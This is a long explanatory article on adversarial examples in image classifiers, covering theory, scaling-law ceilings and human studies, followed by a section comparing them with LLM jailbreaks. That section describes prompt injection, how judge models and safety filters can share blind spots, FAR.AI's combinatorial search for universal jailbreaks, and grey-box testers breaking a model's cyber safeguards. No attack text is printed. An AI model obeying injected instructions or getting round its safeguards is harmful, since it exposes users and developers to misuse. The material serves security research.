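Here ε is the allowed change per number, and c and c′ are constants. Ignoring the logarithm, quadrupling the input length doubles the requirement. A 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the gap would be about seven times as large. The lower limit applies to every learning algorithm, even one with unlimited computing power.

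The gap can disappear with a different kind of data. In the paper's second model, every number is either +1 or −1, and the noise flips some of them. Rounding each number back to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robust accuracy too. Most pixels in MNIST digits are close to black or white, and a network with a similar step added needed far fewer training digits to become robust. The step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, as one would expect for photographs with many intermediate pixel values.

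In experiments on more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, Schmidt and colleagues also found that clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network withstood attacks on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of the test images. Schmidt's team suggested that the dataset might be too small to train a standard network robustly.

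Bubeck and colleagues replied that robust learning does not require exponentially many examples. If a list of N candidate classifiers contains a robust one, the number of examples needed to find a good one grows only with the logarithm of N. The Gaussian model has essentially 2^d possible versions, so on the order of d examples are enough, though a fixed set of 50,000 photographs may still be too small.

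The later gains from generated images support the prediction that more data helps, but they also suggest that a lack of information was not the only obstacle. The generator that Gowal and colleagues used in 2021 was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, so the generator and classifier together form one learning algorithm that uses no outside data. A lower limit like Schmidt's on the amount of data needed applies to every algorithm, so no such limit ruled out the higher scores they reached. The original images contained information about robust classification that earlier training had failed to extract, and nobody knows how much is still unextracted.

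### The cost of computation

The reply about data assumes that the learner can check every candidate classifier, which is possible in theory but not in practice. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task in which a simple linear classifier can learn to separate the two classes, but small changes to the input can fool it. A robust classifier exists, and a modest number of examples is enough to identify it, but no efficient algorithm of a very broad type can find it.

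In their construction, both classes look like plain Gaussian noise in most directions. The classes differ robustly only in a few hidden directions, and even there their averages, variances and many finer statistics match those of Gaussian noise. An algorithm that relies on such statistics has almost nothing to guide its search for those directions.

The proof covers algorithms that learn through statistical queries. Each query returns the average of some function over the data, with a small error, and the algorithm never examines individual examples. Most standard methods fit this description, including stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. Bubeck and colleagues proved that the number of queries needed for robust learning in their task grows exponentially with the dimension, even if the answers are extremely precise.

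A follow-up, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), removed the restriction to statistical queries. It constructed a task for which some classifier tolerates changes about as large as the inputs themselves, and proved that finding a robust classifier is infeasible under a standard cryptographic assumption.

These results prove that hard tasks of this kind exist, but they don't show that classifying photographs is one of them. The constructions deliberately hide the robust signal, much as a cipher hides a message, whereas the shape of a cat is visible in a photograph. Human vision shows that a robust classifier can run quickly once it exists, but not that one can be learned quickly from 50,000 small pictures.

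### The size of the network

Robustness might also require larger networks than researchers use. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure how smooth a network is by its Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. A low constant makes a network harder to fool. They consider a network with p parameters that fits n training examples of dimension d so closely that it also fits some of the random noise in their labels. Apart from constants and logarithms, such a network satisfies

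$$\text{Lipschitz constant} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

About n parameters are enough for a model to fit n examples with d-dimensional inputs, but its Lipschitz constant, which bounds how much a small change in the input can change the output, is then at least about √d. Keeping the constant near 1 takes about nd parameters, d times as many.

The proof uses concentration of measure again. A smooth function of many variables has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it is very unlikely to output +1 on one random half of the examples and −1 on the other. For a function with Lipschitz constant L, the chance of matching all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. For at least one of them to have a realistic chance of fitting the labels, p has to be at least about nd/L².

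Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. If digits vary in only 15 to 150 independent ways, the law predicts between 1 and 10 million parameters. The older rule of one parameter per example predicts tens of thousands. For ImageNet they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as robust networks had at the time. They call these comparisons "highly speculative", partly because the law concerns the overall size of a change to an image, while experiments usually limit the change to each pixel.

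CIFAR-10 gives the idea less support. Its 50,000 training images have 3,072 values each, or 154 million in total. WideResNet-70-16 has more weights than that, 267 million, yet it reached only 57% robust accuracy when trained on CIFAR-10 alone. This result is consistent with the law, which sets a minimum size for fitting the training images smoothly but does not guarantee good results on new ones. It suggests, though, that size was not the main obstacle in that case. The law also does not apply if training stops before the network fits the noise, which Bubeck and Sellke connect with the success of early stopping in adversarial training.

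Later work has widened the law's scope. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) relaxes the assumption that inputs show concentration of measure. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) applies the law to training examples that depend on one another and to networks with several outputs, such as classifiers that score each label.

The 2026 paper also restates the original law with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512 in front of the square root. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, with the other constants set to 1, this version guarantees a Lipschitz constant above 1 only for networks with fewer than about 600 parameters. Mathematicians rarely optimize such constants, so the number of parameters actually needed may be much higher. But the estimates for MNIST and ImageNet assume that the factor in front of the square root is close to 1, which the proof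 does not establish.

### Real but fragile patterns

Ordinary training may not favor a robust classifier, even with enough data, computation and parameters. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that images contain non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by tiny changes. People don't notice these patterns, but a network trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that helps.

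They tested this by training a network on images with apparently wrong labels:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 training image, for example of a dog, and choose a target label such as "cat".
2. Change the image slightly until an ordinary network labels it "cat". To a person it still shows a dog.
3. Store the altered image with the label "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

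The new network classified 63.3% of the normal test images correctly when Ilyas and colleagues chose the target labels at random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original images. If the attacks had only exploited meaningless quirks of the first network, the new network should have learned nothing useful about real cats.

A second version of the experiment is more convincing. With random targets, a little information from the visible content can leak into the new labels, so Ilyas and colleagues also used a fixed rule that, for example, labels every dog "cat". The visible content is now consistently paired with the wrong label, so a network that learned from it would label real dogs as cats and do worse than guessing. The new network still got 43.7% right. On a simplified version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with the fixed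 rule.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They constructed images that kept mainly the patterns a robust network relies on, and ordinary training on these images, without any attacks, produced a fairly robust classifier. When they based the images on an ordinary network instead, the resulting classifier had almost no robustness. Networks trained on similar data also tend to learn the same fragile patterns, which explains why an attack on one network often works on another.

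Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial example works this way. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed attacks that do not carry over to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the broader interpretation by examining the same patterns under other kinds of training, such as self-supervised learning, where a network learns from unlabeled images. The result from Ilyas and colleagues for ordinary supervised training still matters here because that is how people train the classifiers on the benchmark.

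If fragile patterns are useful, giving them up may reduce accuracy, as in the example of Tsipras and colleagues, but it doesn't have to. Ilyas and colleagues also describe artificial data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Only robust training finds it. Ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, because the usual objective does not favor patterns that survive an attack over those that don't.

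## Whether the benchmark can be solved at all

None of these theorems establishes how high a score on CIFAR-10 could go. Bartoldson and colleagues, whose network holds the 2024 record, studied this experimentally. They trained more than 200 networks to measure how robust accuracy grows with network size and data, then examined the attacked images that their best network still got wrong.

### A formula for the remaining error

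A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of training data. Developers of language models use such laws to plan large training runs. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted one to adversarial training and added the quality of the generated images. With their fitted values, it is

$$L = 0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16} + \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}$$

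L is the test-set TRADES loss, which combines performance with and without an attack. N is the number of weights in the network and D the number of training images. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures how far the statistics of the generated images are from those of real ones, so a perfect generator would have an FID of zero.

The first term is the floor, the loss that remains however large the network and the dataset become, and it rises as image quality falls. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the last shrinks as the dataset grows. Both shrink slowly, and doubling N or D reduces the corresponding term by only about 15%. The negative exponent in the last term means that extra images help less when their quality is low.

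To fit the formula, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million images each. They varied image quality by using three image generators and stopping one early, which gave FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. They fitted most of the constants to the 40 runs with the best images, and the two quality exponents to runs with three other sets of images. The formula then accurately predicted the losses for two held-out sets, but it fitted the worst images poorly.

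A straight line converts the loss into robust accuracy:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

The record network has 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. With an FID of 1.65, the three terms are 0.561, 0.059 and 0.075. They add up to a loss of 0.695, which gives a predicted accuracy of about 74%. The network scored 73.71% on AutoAttack.

The formula also showed that earlier researchers had used networks too large for the number of images. With the same computing budget, a network less than a third the size of the previous record holder scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69%.

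### The ceiling and the cost of approaching it

The floor is by far the largest term in the record network's loss. If N and D grew without limit but image quality stayed the same, the loss would fall to 0.561 and accuracy would level off at about 84%. A perfect image generator would lower the floor to 0.48, which corresponds to the predicted accuracy ceiling of about 90%.

Getting near that ceiling would take an impractical amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at around 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect images. That is around 700 million times the computation used to set the record, and it would take 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024 about 3,000 years. The network would have a few trillion weights and would train on tens of trillions of small images. By the same formula, a hundred-thousandfold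 increase in computation, from 10²⁵ to 10³⁰ operations, would raise performance only from about 86% to about 89%.

The cost estimate is a good reason to doubt that anyone will solve the benchmark by scaling up the current method. The exact ceiling is less certain. Nobody has a generator with an FID of zero, and the networks used to fit the straight line had losses of about 0.73 or more, so applying it at a loss of 0.48 goes well beyond the data. The line can't hold everywhere, since it predicts 126% accuracy at zero loss. Bartoldson and colleagues also tried a more complicated formula that puts the minimum loss at 0.52, which corresponds to a ceiling of 87% on the same line.

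Every network in the fit was also a WideResNet trained in much the same way, so the formula describes the limits of only that design and training method. Others could have a different floor. Wu and colleagues reported 74.97% for a vision transformer in 2025, but that is too close to the old record to show whether the floor differs. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore need a further argument for their claim that "perfect robustness is impossible", and they looked for it in the images.

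### What people see in the attacked images

The record network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the attacked versions to three people from their own research group and to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that can interpret images. The raters chose one of the ten labels for each image and marked their confidence as low or high. The three people then classified the unaltered versions.

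The people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, and GPT-4 labelled 44%. Assuming they would all have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly too, the human average over the whole test set is 90.46% and GPT-4's score is 85.31%. The human average is close to the predicted ceiling, and Bartoldson and colleagues took this agreement as support for both estimates.

An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid, meaning they no longer showed the object in their label. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer. In these, the attack had in effect drawn a different object, for example by giving a cat the features of a bird. The other invalid images were too unclear to show any particular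 object.

Removing the invalid images leaves 9,273. The network's 7,371 correct answers are 79.49% of those.

| | All 10,000 images | The 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Record network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People, on average | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Invalid images make up 28% of the network's failures, so flaws in the test account for only a minority of the missing accuracy. The other 1,902 failures, or 19 points of accuracy, are on images that at least some raters could still read.

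Three colleagues are a very small sample, and the figure of 96.46% is partly circular, because the same raters' mistakes decided which images to remove. The attack also doesn't account for all of the human errors. The raters' accuracy averaged 25% lower on attacked images than on the unaltered versions, so their accuracy on the unaltered versions was 85% to 89%, depending on whether the 25% is a relative drop or a drop in percentage points. They would therefore have made a third or more of their mistakes without any attack. CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny, and some are hard to recognize even when unaltered.

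Other weaknesses make people look better than they are. Nobody checked the assumption that people would classify the remaining 7,371 images correctly, and if they got 2% of them wrong, the human average would fall from 90.46% to 89%. The attack was also designed to fool the network, and Bartoldson and colleagues point out that their figures don't measure how people would do against an attack designed to fool people. Either the human average or the predicted ceiling could easily be several points off, so the close match between them is probably partly luck.

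It is much safer to conclude that some changes within the 8/255 budget alter what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo that found the same for ImageNet photographs under a different kind of budget. People were easier to fool when the attack had targeted a robust network, so invalid images may become more common as networks become more robust. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* also reports that changes within 8/255 "not infrequently" affected human perception, but this was an informal observation made while defending one model. Nobody seems to have repeated the human study with a larger group.

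### Models that ignore real changes

A perfect score is still mathematically possible, because the classes in CIFAR-10 are far enough apart. But a classifier that achieved it would have to answer "horse" for a picture of a horse even if an attack had changed the picture so much that everyone saw a dog.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that robust models do make this mistake. They used the MNIST digits because MNIST was the only dataset on which researchers had achieved strong robustness. Their attack changes the digit without changing the model's answer, the reverse of an ordinary attack.

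For each digit, their program searched the dataset for the most similar digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and changed the original towards that digit as far as the per-pixel limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program succeeded on 37% of its digits and the researcher on 88%.

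One of the tested models had a mathematical proof that it would keep the original label for 87% of test digits, whatever an attacker did within that limit. It kept the original label on 96% of the program's images, but agreed with people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade images. The proof was correct, but it only covered keeping the original label, so the model was wrong when people saw a different digit in the changed image.

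Robust training had made this problem worse. When the program's attack succeeded at a smaller limit of 0.3, an undefended network's label matched people's new label in 33% of cases, while the label from the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues never did. Models trained against larger changes generally did worse, and even training with limits below 0.1 did some harm.

A limit of 0.4 is about thirteen times the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so these results don't apply directly to CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that CIFAR-10 models trained for a budget of 32/255 were already too insensitive, but they did not test any at 8/255. Four years later, Bartoldson and colleagues found invalid images that suggest the standard budget has a milder form of the same problem.

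*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports a related failure outside the perturbation budget. Its attack makes large, visible changes that leave an image hard for people to recognise, while the model still gives the original, correct label. On CIFAR-10, the target model labelled all the altered images as before, but a separate model standing in for human viewers recognised only about 49% of them. Adversarial training did not help. The direct evidence from people is a pilot with only five participants.

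A smaller budget would reduce the number of invalid images, but no single budget is right. Suppose a small change can turn a picture into a picture of something else, while a larger change, such as a shift in brightness, leaves it looking the same. If the budget is too small to include the first change, a model can be robust within it and still fail on the harmless shift. If the budget includes the first change, the model has to ignore a change that matters. A distance measure would avoid this problem if it placed every image that keeps its label closer to the original than any image that doesn't. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because anyone who had it could label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

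### What real attackers do

The budget also leaves out most of what an attacker would try. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found no compelling example of a real system whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could notice. Well over fifty recent papers had assumed roughly this kind of attacker, and many described their work as a contribution to security.

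Real attackers have other constraints. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but the viewers want to watch the match and will put up with obvious cropping or a wide border. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can write the message from scratch. The most popular example in the literature was a stop sign altered subtly to confuse a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, and that a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

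They also tried a few crude attacks on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its limit of 0.3 per pixel. When they let the attacker change the background freely but not the digit, the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also worked well and required no knowledge of the network. It took a median of six tries to cause a mistake.

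An attacker may not have to alter an image to fool a model. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. The CIFAR-10 network with the record for robustness misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered images, so this takes about 16 tries on average. The best ordinary classifier misclassifies 0.5%, so it takes about 200. Robust training has therefore made the network easier to fool for an attacker who can choose the image.

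Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with his colleagues on this in a section of his own. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and a gradient attack on an undefended model finds an error almost every time. In his view, the right balance between clean and robust accuracy depends on how often an attacker is present. By that standard the record network does fairly well. Once attacks within the budget exceed about 7% of inputs, it makes fewer mistakes overall than an ordinary model that gets 99.5% of normal images right and every attacked one wrong.

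Gilmer and colleagues also trace the field's interest in this problem to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who intended small pixel changes as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. Instead, the best solutions came from training directly on the score, and did not seem to work against other kinds of attack. Gilmer and colleagues count it as a benefit that the exact rules made papers easy to write, but they saw little sign that those papers made any system more secure.

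### Robustness to other kinds of change

Several groups have since tested whether robustness extends beyond the attacks used in training. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) covers 32 attacks of five types on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Robustness to one type did not always carry over to another. Training against elastic deformations, which warp the image slightly, sometimes made models more vulnerable to other changes.

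*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) made a similar comparison between 48 models trained against eight further kinds of attack and models trained in the usual ways. The most popular defence, training with the standard pixel budget, limits how much each pixel can change. It gave less protection against these attacks than training with a limit on the overall length of the change.

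Training against several kinds of attack at once has worked poorly. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in a simple statistical setting, greater robustness to one kind of change necessarily reduces robustness to another. They found similar trade-offs on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Even on MNIST, the dataset where robustness to a single limit on pixel changes is easiest to achieve, a network trained against three different limits reached only about 50% robust accuracy, partly because of gradient masking.

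A more promising approach replaces the pixel budget with a distance closer to human perception. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses one called LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal responses to two images. It gives similar values to changes that people find similarly noticeable, whether pixel noise or spatial distortion. On CIFAR-10, a model trained against attacks limited by this distance withstood a range of other attacks better than models trained on those attacks, and took a quarter of the time to train.

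This suggests that the pixel budget limited robustness, since a different target gave broader protection with much the same method. However, LPIPS is itself a neural network, so an attacker may be able to fool it too. Gilmer and colleagues had already noted that it is awkward to measure the robustness of neural networks with another neural network.

### The case for the pixel budget

Defenders of the benchmark never claimed that it covered every attack. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small pixel changes "necessary but not sufficient", and say that researchers chose the limits on the size of these changes so that the true label should stay the same. Carlini and colleagues add that an attack outside a defence's stated limits can show that the defence has little practical use, but does not break it, because its designers never claimed to stop such attacks.

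*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) gives a fuller defence. It concedes that the main complaint has force. The complaint is that the budget is too weak, because real attackers can make larger changes, and too strong, because few of them control every pixel. But the paper argues that pixel-level robustness is the foundation for other kinds, and that nobody can write down what it means for two images to have the same content. The proof by Tramèr and colleagues supports the second argument. Until someone solves vision, there will be no correct definition of "the same content", and any exact benchmark will have to use an approximation.

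The argument from necessity is sound but limited. The 1,902 valid images show that the best CIFAR-10 network still falls well short even within the pixel budget. But a high score matters only if robustness to pixel changes leads to other kinds of robustness, and the transfer experiments give little reason to expect that. Robustness within the budget also isn't necessary for the roughly 7% of test images that the attack made invalid, because a classifier that labeled those images as people do would lose points.

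## Jailbreaks: a similar problem without an exact statement

Much of the research on attacks has moved from image classifiers to language models. A jailbreak resembles an adversarial example, since in both cases someone looks for an input that makes a model do what its developer trained it not to do. Jailbreak research deals with the real attackers that the pixel benchmark leaves out, but it has no counterpart to the 8/255 budget and no agreed score like robust accuracy.

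*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two problems part by part. In the title, ML means machine learning and LLMs are large language models. Two of the paper's four authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had earlier broken many image defences. The four argue that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the pixel problem, and warn that another decade of work may bring little meaningful progress.

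### How to tell whether an attack worked

A computer can instantly check whether an attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier worked by seeing if the classifier's label differs from the one in the dataset. An attack on a language model works if the answer is harmful, and nobody has a formal definition of "harmful". If a user types in a dangerous passage and asks the model to repeat it, the answer contains dangerous text, but the user has learned nothing. Instructions for a weapon may also look convincing but be useless, and Rando and colleagues note that people without specialist knowledge struggle to tell such instructions from ones that work.

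Early jailbreak studies tested whether an attack had worked by searching the model's answer for fixed phrases. Most researchers now give the answer to another language model, called a judge, which classifies it as harmful or not. Judges are less accurate than people, and many count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attacker may also be able to fool the judge.

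A less obvious problem arises when a developer protects a model with a filter that resembles the judge. Suppose both miss the same tenth of harmful answers. The filter blocks the other nine-tenths, and the judge flags none of the answers that get through. The defence gets a perfect score, although one harmful answer in ten reaches the attacker.

It is also harder to measure how much less useful a defence makes a language model for ordinary users. For an image classifier, the loss is the drop in clean accuracy on a fixed test set. A language model that refuses every request is safe but useless, and people use these models for so many different tasks that no single test set can measure the loss.

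Some attacks on language models have a clear test of success. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page, to make the model take an action its user didn't ask for. Researchers can check, for example, whether the model sent an unauthorised email. But the attacker can still write anything, so a clear test of success doesn't make the problem exact.

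### An attacker without a budget

Researchers set a pixel budget, which limits how far an attacker can change an image, because the right answer depends on the image. If an attacker swaps a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is still correct. Jailbreaks need no such limit, because instructions for a bomb are harmful whatever prompt produced them. The attacker can therefore use text of any length and style.

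Some researchers allow even stronger attackers, who can retrain the model or delete parts of it. This makes sense for a language model because the attacker only wants the harmful information and doesn't care what else the model can still do. Allowing it would be pointless for an image classifier, because the attacker could simply retrain it to be inaccurate.

Without a budget, researchers have no common measure of an attacker's strength. They also lose the basis for the best image defences, since randomised smoothing certifies robustness within a set distance and adversarial training searches a defined set of changes for the worst one. Developers of language models instead train on known attacks or add filters that screen inputs and outputs. According to Rando and colleagues, nobody can analyse or quantify the security of the resulting systems in a well-defined way.

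### Searching through text

PGD can move pixel values by small amounts, but text is made of separate units, and there is no word a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". Researchers also have no loss function that measures harm, so they have to maximise a rough stand-in for it. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting optimisation as extremely inefficient and close to random search.

Automated attacks on image classifiers work better than human ones, so a fixed program like AutoAttack can produce a meaningful score. The best attacks on language models, however, often come from human experts, so a person may still succeed where an automated attack fails. Similarly, a gradient attack on an image defence can fail because of gradient masking, even when the defence is not robust.

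### Systems that change without notice

Anyone can repeat a test on a RobustBench model years later, but many of the leading language models run only on their developers' servers. Developers update these models without announcing it and add filters that outsiders can't inspect. When an attack from a published paper fails, an outsider may not know whether the paper was wrong or the developer has since blocked the attack.

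Anyone with the code can still repeat Carlini's attacks on Sabre. A researcher who breaks a closed language model can publish the attack, but the developer may have replaced the model before anyone else tries it.

### The opposing views

Rando and colleagues also set out four opposing views. Some researchers see the loss of exact rules as a good sign, because the field has turned from a toy problem to real security. They could have invented a toy version of jailbreaking, for example one in which the attacker may only add a passage of fixed length, but have mostly chosen not to. The attackers are real, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, a 2026 commentary, mentions Russian cybercriminals who have already used jailbreaks.

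Rando and colleagues accept that exposing a real weakness is valuable when the harm is clear, even if nobody can quantify it. For scientific understanding, they recommend working on smaller, exact problems, and argue that a field that can't make progress on those is unlikely to make progress on vaguer ones. That is fair, but solving the smaller problem may not help with the larger one. Robustness to small pixel changes has often not protected models against other attacks.

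Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial examples. A classifier has to give the label "guacamole" to images of guacamole but never to images of a cat, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can be expressed in many ways, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that look innocent. Some newer defences look for signs of harmful behaviour inside the model. Researchers have already bypassed several of these defences, which resemble the detectors for adversarial images that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017.

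Many companies try to make failures rare by adding layers of protection and keeping the details secret. Rando and colleagues agree that this has protected users, but they object that complicated, secret systems are hard to test properly, and that security has suffered in the past when researchers couldn't examine a system.

The last opposing view is that protection has already improved, since newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues concede that this may generally be true, but they distinguish average-case progress, where fewer of the attacks in some collection work, from worst-case progress, where even the best possible attack no longer works. They think there has been barely any worst-case progress.

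### Attack cost and worst-case security

A model can become harder to jailbreak and still be insecure in the worst case. Worst-case security depends only on whether a reliable jailbreak exists, not on how much time or money it takes to find one. If experts used to need ten minutes to find one and now need a week, attacks have become much harder, but the model still fails in the worst case.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is an estimate of worst-case security, since it doesn't depend on how long an attack took to succeed. For language models, the effort an attack takes may matter more in practice. An attacker who downloads an image classifier can try a million changes unnoticed, but someone attacking a language model has to send each attempt to the developer's servers, and the developer can watch for suspicious patterns and close the account.

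Average success rates measure neither quantity directly, and they depend heavily on the conditions of the test. Cisco attacked 15 language models, first with single messages and then over several turns. Single messages succeeded in 2.19% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, and longer conversations in 11.16%. The rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 but fell for three Amazon models. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks against it by almost 45 percentage points.

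### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The nonprofit FAR.AI launched a public leaderboard for jailbreaks in July 2026, described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 67 techniques, adapting most of them from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. They drew 1,000 combinations at random from more than 100 million possible ones, and one experienced tester put together another 500 by hand.

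Timm and colleagues tried these combinations on harmful requests in five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber), with 72 requests per domain. Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so they worked in stages. A combination had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least 12 of another 24. It counted as a universal jailbreak if it then succeeded on at least 54 of the full 72 (75%).

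| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The leaderboard thus measures attack cost. The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would really cost. The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit, not an amount anyone spent. A search that finds no attack can't show that none exists, so FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". By the usual formula, 1,000 failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of up to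 0.3%, or about one combination in 330.

The test is also easier than the one researchers now expect an image defence to pass. Timm and colleagues fixed every attack in advance and left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, because these take far more resources to run. They tested the models only in ordinary chat, without tools, and checked whether the answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct.

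Like most jailbreak researchers, they relied on automated judges. For an attack to count as a success, three judges, all based on the language model GPT-5.4 mini, had to agree that the answer complied with the request, stayed relevant and contained enough of the harmful content on a checklist. Members of FAR.AI's team labelled 600 answers by hand, and the judges' verdicts matched their labels on 89.0% of them. The judges counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes.

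Those misses matter because they can push a successful attack below the 75% threshold. If the judges missed successes at the same rate for every attack, one that worked on all 72 requests would score about 76% and barely pass, while one that worked on 90% of them would score about 69% and not count. In biology the judges missed 33% of successes, so at a uniform rate even an attack that always worked would score only 67%. Some attacks on an older model, Grok 4.3, did pass in biology, so the miss rate must vary between attacks. The counts are still probably too low, and the judges' misses may partly explain why the number of expert-built universal jailbreaks in biology fell from ten for Grok 4.3 to none for Grok 4.5.

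Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed jailbreaks, but argue that the judges' error rates are too similar between models to change the ranking. This argument is convincing for Grok and Gemini but less certain for the two strongest models, because the hand-labelled answers came from earlier Claude and GPT models that attackers had rarely broken, which left few successful attacks for the judges to miss. The judges also run on an OpenAI model, so they could miss the same jailbreaks as the filters that protect GPT-5.6 Sol. The results don't suggest that this happened, and a difference of 385 to 0 is hard to explain by judging errors alone.

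A newer model isn't always safer. Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, in every domain except biology. The immediate predecessors of the two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, already had none. Timm and colleagues attribute the strong results to more than a year of work on layered defences. But an attacker can choose the least protected model that is capable enough for the task, so one company's safeguards don't prevent misuse of another company's model.

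### Testers with inside information

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published a few days before FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, contains a much less reassuring finding about the model's safeguards. It reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every one of several rounds of testing, often within hours. Some of them worked for long, multi-step tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. They also appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

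The institute's testers had grey-box access, more than the public gets but less than full access to the model. They could read the reasoning of the monitor that checks the model's answers and the exact wording of the policy it applies. They also learned immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the testers had found, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

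The two results are compatible. FAR.AI estimated how much it would cost an attacker without inside information to find a universal jailbreak by combining known techniques at random. The institute tested something much closer to worst-case security, which a single universal jailbreak is enough to disprove. Blocking the reported jailbreaks doesn't show that the system is secure, because others may remain.

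FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in the previous model, GPT-5.5, either. But the institute's experts had found one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

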